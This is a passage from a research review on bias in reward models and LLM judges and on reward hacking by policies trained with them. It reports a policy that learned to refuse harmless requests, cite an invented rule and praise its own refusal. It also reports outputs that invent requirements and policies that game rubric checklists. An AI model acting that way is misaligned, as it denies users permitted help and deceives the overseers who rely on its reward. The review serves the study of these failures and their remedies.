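Style bias in a reward model can carry over to the policy. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and the policies trained with them. When the evaluation controlled for style, scores tended to drop less for policies whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy on chat. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba gained two to three points by rewarding reasons, but they measured this gain in the overall RM-Bench score, which would also rise if their judges caught more errors without becoming less biased by style.

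### Shorter answers from rationale-enriched DPO

A rationale can weaken length bias by directing the model to content, or strengthen it by stating the bias explicitly, as "Response 2 is more detailed" does. The clearest evidence on length comes from rationale-enriched DPO. The table gives average lengths for the training responses and for the trained policies' outputs on test prompts. Just and colleagues measured the training responses in characters. They state no unit for the outputs, but their published samples suggest that these lengths are also in characters.

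| Dataset | Winning responses | Losing responses | DPO outputs | Outputs with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

Training with rationales cut output length by 82% on Orca and 37% on UltraFeedback, which Just and colleagues describe as reduced verbosity bias. The UltraFeedback result supports that description, because the DPO policy's outputs were far longer than the average response in the data, while those of the policy trained with rationales almost exactly matched the average preferred response in length. On Orca, the outputs of the policy trained with rationales were less than half as long as the average preferred response, which looks more like a new bias toward brevity.

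The trained model may have learned that preference from the Orca rationales. All three general rationales that Just and colleagues published for this dataset criticise the losing response for unnecessary material. Orca's winning responses are shorter on average, so a model writing a rationale with knowledge of the winner can often cite brevity. UltraFeedback's winning responses are longer on average, so the model can cite brevity less often, and the reduction was smaller on that dataset.

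Those three rationales are about 310, 350 and 440 characters long, and their average is very close to the 364 characters of the policy's answers. This could be a coincidence, but a policy trained heavily on short explanations might learn to write short texts whatever the explanations are about.

The DPO policy's responses were 2.6 times as long as the average preferred response in Orca, although the labels in that dataset favour shorter responses on average. One test question asks where a narrator who plans to spend a semester in Finland will be in a few months. The policy trained with rationales answers in two sentences. The DPO policy gives the same answer, then discusses long-distance relationships at such length that the paper prints only part of the response. This policy may have become bad at ending its responses, which is a different fault from rating long answers too highly. Supervised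 text other than rationales might also have corrected that fault.

The effect also depends on the prompt. When asked for a newspaper article, the policy trained with rationales wrote about as much as the DPO policy. On AlpacaEval, the two policies' average response lengths differed by less than 1% with either starting model, even though both policies had trained on Orca. The fivefold difference is therefore specific to prompts like those in the Orca test set.

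Shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. Given a one-sentence summary about two cricketers called up by Ireland, both policies wrote articles that invented the players' ages, 23 and 21 in one and 21 and 23 in the other. Even the gains of about one point on TriviaQA may come partly from brevity, because exact-match scoring may not count a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

A direct test would be to delete every remark about length or formatting from the rationales and train the policy again. If the Orca outputs stayed near 364 characters, praise for conciseness wouldn't be the cause of their length. The reversed rationales could have provided a similar test, since some of them should praise rambling. However, Just and colleagues report only win rates for the policy trained on them.

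### Judges with and without written reasons

Writing out its reasoning before the verdict may help a judge detect padding that adds nothing to a response. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested this by turning reasoning on and off in Qwen3-4B. The researchers padded the losing response, swapped the order of the responses, labeled one assistant as, for example, ChatGPT or a human expert, or added an irrelevant sentence about one assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same in two RewardBench categories.

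| Change | Chat-Hard, no reasoning | Chat-Hard, reasoning | Reasoning category, no reasoning | Reasoning category, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | 84.1 | 89.1 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
| Order swapped | 72.8 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 96.4 |
| Losing response padded | 59.5 | 71.9 | 88.3 | 95.1 |
| Assistant's identity named | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 96.6 |

Reasoning made verdicts steadier in every row except the Chat-Hard figure for named identities, where the drop is small enough to be due to chance. Part of the improvement is unrelated to length, because verdicts also became steadier when the only change was an irrelevant sentence about the animal shelter. Without reasoning, padding lowered consistency in Chat-Hard by 25 points more than the irrelevant sentence did. With reasoning, the difference was 17 points. This suggests that reasoning removed about a third of the effect of padding,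 but the estimate is rough because the padding test used only pairs with checkable answers. For response order, the difference fell only from 11 points to 9 in Chat-Hard, but it fell from 8 points to almost nothing in the Reasoning category, where the judge can often work out the answer.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, control for random changes in verdicts by sending each original prompt twice. They measure bias as the share of verdicts that change after an edit minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. If padding changes 15% of verdicts and repetition changes 5%, the bias is 10 percentage points.

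One study compared seven judges that write a short explanation with eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each verdict and no text. All eight typed models were biased in three to eight of twelve tests, and all changed verdicts when the responses swapped places. The explaining judges released in 2026 rarely changed verdicts after a swap and were less biased overall. However, these judges differ from the typed models in much more than their explanations, and the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

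Tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was only meant to be clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite could undo that advantage.

Reasoning seems to reduce position bias more than length bias. *Reliability without Validity* measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and how often the judge picks the first response. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the least, at 0.002, and Qwen3-8B had the most, at 0.192. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias towards padded answers was almost as strong as Llama's, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had almost none. A judge can detect position bias by considering both orders,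 but it may treat extra length as thoroughness and cite it as a reason. Outcome-only training made such style-based reasons more common.

The earlier Con-J experiment gives stronger support for rationales, which helped the judge resist a planted bias. The versions with and without rationales had the same starting model and labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of rationales better than comparing different families of judges.

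Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative and 7 scalar judges on JudgeBiasBench and found significant biases in both groups. One of the benchmark's edits adds confident wording, such as "undoubtedly", to a false answer. Another places a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between two responses, so that the second looks like a correction of the first. Judges that have learned to reason might be especially susceptible to this edit, because such phrases often precede real corrections in their own text.

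The position of an answer option can affect a scalar reward model, even though the model scores one response at a time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, and reward models' results differed by 2% to 28% across positions.

### Direct remedies

Developers who want to correct length bias don't need rationales. As Just and colleagues note, Park and colleagues proposed length-regularized DPO in 2024 because DPO can exploit response length. The method subtracts a penalty of α per unit of length from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty adds

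α(|w| − |ℓ|)

to the implied gap in the loss, where |w| and |ℓ| are the lengths of the winning and losing responses.

Suppose α is 0.005 per character. With UltraFeedback's average lengths, the winner is 181 characters longer, which adds 0.9 to the gap. Before training, the predicted probability of the label is 0.71 instead of 0.50, and the size of the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.29. With Orca's average lengths, the winner is 194 characters shorter, and the size of the gradient rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the longer response won therefore have less influence on training, and pairs in which the shorter one won have more.

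Just and colleagues did not compare rationales with this length penalty. The penalty gives developers more control, because they can adjust α until the outputs have a suitable length. With rationales, the change in length depends on which qualities happen to be praised in the generated text. The two methods aren't substitutes, however, because a length penalty can't teach a policy that respiration consumes oxygen.

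Another remedy is to change the training pairs. OffsetBias is a dataset built from typical errors in responses to make judges more robust. In the RM-Bench table, the OffsetBias model's accuracy drops 34.4 points from Easy to Hard, compared with 43.2 for FsfairX, another Llama-3 reward model. The OffsetBias model is 6.9 points more accurate than FsfairX on Hard and only 1.9 points less accurate on Easy. The models may differ in other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect from weaker style bias.

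Zhou and colleagues target particular biases by writing losing responses that contain the misleading feature, such as a confident tone or a false citation. They use these pairs to train generative judges with reinforcement learning and scalar models with a contrastive loss. They report that this reduces bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability.

Some methods do not change the training data. *One Bias After Another* removes information about position from a reward model's internal representation, which reduced position bias in three models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers features that a program can count, namely characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the judge writes a critique of its own possible bias and then evaluates the responses again.

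All these methods require someone to identify the bias first. A rationale that points out a false claim doesn't, so it could in principle weaken a bias that nobody has thought to test. Researchers could check this by training the same model on the same pairs with a length penalty, with debiased pairs and with rationales, then comparing Easy and Hard accuracy separately. To compare policies, they would also need win rates at equal output length. Developers can also combine the methods, for instance by using a length penalty and discarding rationales whose only point is that one response is shorter.

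## Policies that exploit judges that write reasons

A policy exploits a judge when it learns to earn more reward without writing better responses. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a pattern in which the reward model's score keeps improving during training while the quality of the responses eventually gets worse. Neither writing reasons nor scoring high on a benchmark protects a judge from this.

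### Why a benchmark can miss an exploit

Suppose a judge overrates any response that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 pairs. This flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But in reinforcement learning, each response with the phrase earns extra reward, so the policy uses it more and more, and the judge may end up overrating nearly every response.

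Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and they studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Their predictor, called exposure, is

N · p · f,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of responses in which the policy produces the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate that appears only 0.5% of the time earns about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the less convincing pattern first.

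Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only 6. The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. One judge had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was trained from. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

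Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In the version of GRPO used here, an exploit that earns the only reward in a group of eight responses gets an advantage of +2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of +0.54. A policy therefore learns an exploit fastest on prompts it can't answer well.

These experiments were artificial in that Lyu and colleagues planted the 14 patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data. They did so because the 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced the patterns by itself. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

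### Two judges with nearly equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B gave reasons that failed to match the reference more often than Qwen3-14B did, even though the two models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
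| Spurious share of correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| – RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| – PPE human preferences | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge then supervised a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

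Lai and colleagues think the policy amplified superficial cues that RRM-32B rewards. This is plausible, but they don't identify the cues, and the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training. The version of RM-R1 distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would be a useful third case because its accuracy is similar and its spurious share on HelpSteer3, 50.7%, is between the other two judges' shares.

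The earlier comparison, in which the fidelity score predicted policy quality much better than accuracy did, covered only seven judges. They were RRM-32B and six Qwen3 models, four of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves. Lower fidelity also didn't always lead to a worse policy. Outcome-only training lowered a 14B judge's fidelity by 4 to 8 points on every benchmark, but the policy trained with that judge scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the policy trained with the original judge.

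### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared judges that write reasons with judges that don't. The study used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold standard. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses from 0 to 9 to create training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, and later graded the policies trained with those judges. Some judges were trained to output only the score. Others were trained first to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and a third group was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

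The table shows how well each judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and how GPT-OSS-120B rated the trained policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Rating of the policies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
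| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. Agreement on the fixed test again did not predict the outcome, since the 4B judge with imitated reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B less than the 14B score-only judge did.

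The policies trained with imitated reasoning got high ratings without writing good responses. They improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their ratings rose quickly. Liu and colleagues at Meta read the outputs and found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, claim that a rule prohibited them, and praise its own refusal. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected, including one where the user had only asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success.

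The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training as a judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to the baseline's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. Its outputs included invented requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's. The Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges scored lower on this benchmark.

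Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning. But a small judge trained to imitate the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the gold-standard judge, may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge would also fool the large one. The policy's high ratings would then reflect how well the exploit transfers between judges rather than the quality of the small judge's supervision.

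### Whether reasons delay, change or hide exploitation

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by contrast, the judges that gave only an answer usually trained the higher-rated policies. However, the paper's reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning without imitating the grader's reasoning, and judges trained that way also produced low-rated policies in the Meta experiment. The paper's grader also gives only an answer, as its more successful judges did. In both experiments, then, the highest-rated policies came from the judges that worked most like the grader. *Scaling Laws* raises a related possibility, that preferences shared by the grader and the answer-only judges account for part of those judges' advantage.

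In the paper's own check with a different grader, Qwen3-235B preferred the responses from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). This is consistent with no difference, which supports some caution.

In the *Scaling Laws* experiments, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. Larger policies also peaked earlier under a 4B reasoning judge, at around step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B one. Training the judge for longer didn't necessarily help. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

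More reasoning may delay exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges that wrote about 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 982 tokens of reasoning per response. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high rewards faster and showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with the 200-token judge. Policies trained with the 982-token judge received the highest ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, although the exploit accounts for at least some of those high ratings.

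The exploits also differed by type of judge. Training with a score-only judge produced outputs that GPT-OSS-120B rated as poor, while a judge with imitated reasoning led to outputs that presented an argument for the judge to accept, with a supposed rule and a conclusion. The second exploit was harder to detect automatically because the usual warning sign, a gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, did not appear.

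### Exploiting a checklist

Many developers now give the judge a rubric for each prompt and have it decide whether the response meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with judges that explain each decision. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and graded the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

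Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three graders rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

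The judges mostly erred in three ways, each accounting for about a third of cases. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited something the response never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response. After a policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three graders preferred its response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

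This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something. A policy can meet such criteria by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting, and a rubric writer can't list every way the additions might be wrong. Checklists of human reasons could have the same gap, because they record faults people found in earlier responses, not the ones a policy will develop later.

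### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Retraining the judge

Developers can add discovered exploits to the judge's training data as examples of bad responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted answers with no real content. The researchers fine-tuned new judges on data designed to correct this and report that these judges are more robust.

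After a repair of this kind, the policy may exploit another flaw. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule in four runs, the policy exploited a different one each time, and exposure correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier remedies typically require developers to know the misleading feature in advance, or fix the reward model once and don't monitor it afterwards.

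One way to address this is to retrain the reward model after each round on new responses from the policy. In simulations with a reward model as the gold standard, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that exploitation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust option, though it gave the policy less room to improve. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead trains a separate policy to search for a reward model's failures. Both methods could extend to judges that write reasons, but if a judge has inherited its gold standard's weaknesses, the gold standard would mislabel the responses that exploit them.

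#### Reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer helps a judge recognise a correct response, but it doesn't prevent exploitation. The judges in *One Token* and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments all had reference answers. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised the agreement of Liu and colleagues' 14B judge by about two points, but the policies trained with it still ended with low ratings.

Rubrics might work better if they had more criteria about what a response should avoid, or if they were updated during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work suggesting that either change can help. Mahmoud and colleagues propose both changes but did not test them.

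#### Limits on length and on change

Lai and colleagues gave a response the lowest reward if it was longer than a reference response by more than a set margin, which was 60% for short references and fell to 40% for long ones. This rule applied in every run and didn't prevent the collapse with RRM-32B. It may have blocked one easy exploit, but there was no run without the rule for comparison.

Policies trained with Liu and colleagues' score-only judges also hacked the reward despite a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In *Scaling Laws*, weakening the corresponding DPO constraint generally improved the policy within the tested range. A strong constraint can slow exploitation, but it also slows genuine improvement.

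#### Stronger judges and several judges

A stronger judge is the best-supported remedy for exploitation, though it did not eliminate the problem in any of the following experiments. In the rubric experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. Larger score-only judges delayed exploitation in the Meta experiment, and larger judges generally trained better policies in *Scaling Laws*, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

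Liu and colleagues recommend trying several judges, a common suggestion, but they did not test it. Mahmoud and colleagues used three models only to grade finished responses. The iterated RLHF paper cites an earlier study whose title states that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A second judge helps less if it shares the first judge's weaknesses. If two judges each accept an exploit 60% of the time and their errors are independent, both accept it 36% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both still accept it 60% of the time. The Llama policy's refusals fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which come from the same developer, so judges from different developers might offer more protection.

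#### Stopping in time

Developers can also try to stop training before quality falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This can reveal exploits that the stronger model detects, but not those that work on both models.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three graders' scores peaked. The training judge's own reward kept rising until the end or almost the end,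 so with a weak judge it gave no useful signal to stop.

### Whether people would notice from the reasons

None of these experiments measured how often people spot an exploit by reading a judge's explanations. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that language models' outputs often appear coherent and plausible even when wrong. It also notes that the studies of self-explaining judges it reviewed did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

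The essay example shows how misleading an explanation can be. GPT-OSS-120B wrote that the rules disallowed the essay, that the refusal was correct and offered alternatives, and that there was no adversarial content. It then gave the response 9 out of 9. There was nothing wrong with the request, but someone who read only this explanation would probably conclude that the policy had handled a prohibited request well.

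Explanations are more useful when there is another judgment to compare them with. Mahmoud and colleagues identified the three common errors by having GPT-5.4 compare the training judge's explanation with those of the three graders in over 53,000 disputed decisions. Disagreement between the models had already identified which decisions to examine, and the explanations then showed why the judge had gone wrong.

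Some exploits can't appear in the explanation of a single verdict. In one *Scaling Laws* run, 94% of the policy's highest-rated stories opened with the same line. A judge that reads two stories at a time can't detect how common the line is, so it may praise the opening every time. A person who read twenty of the stories in a row would notice the repetition.
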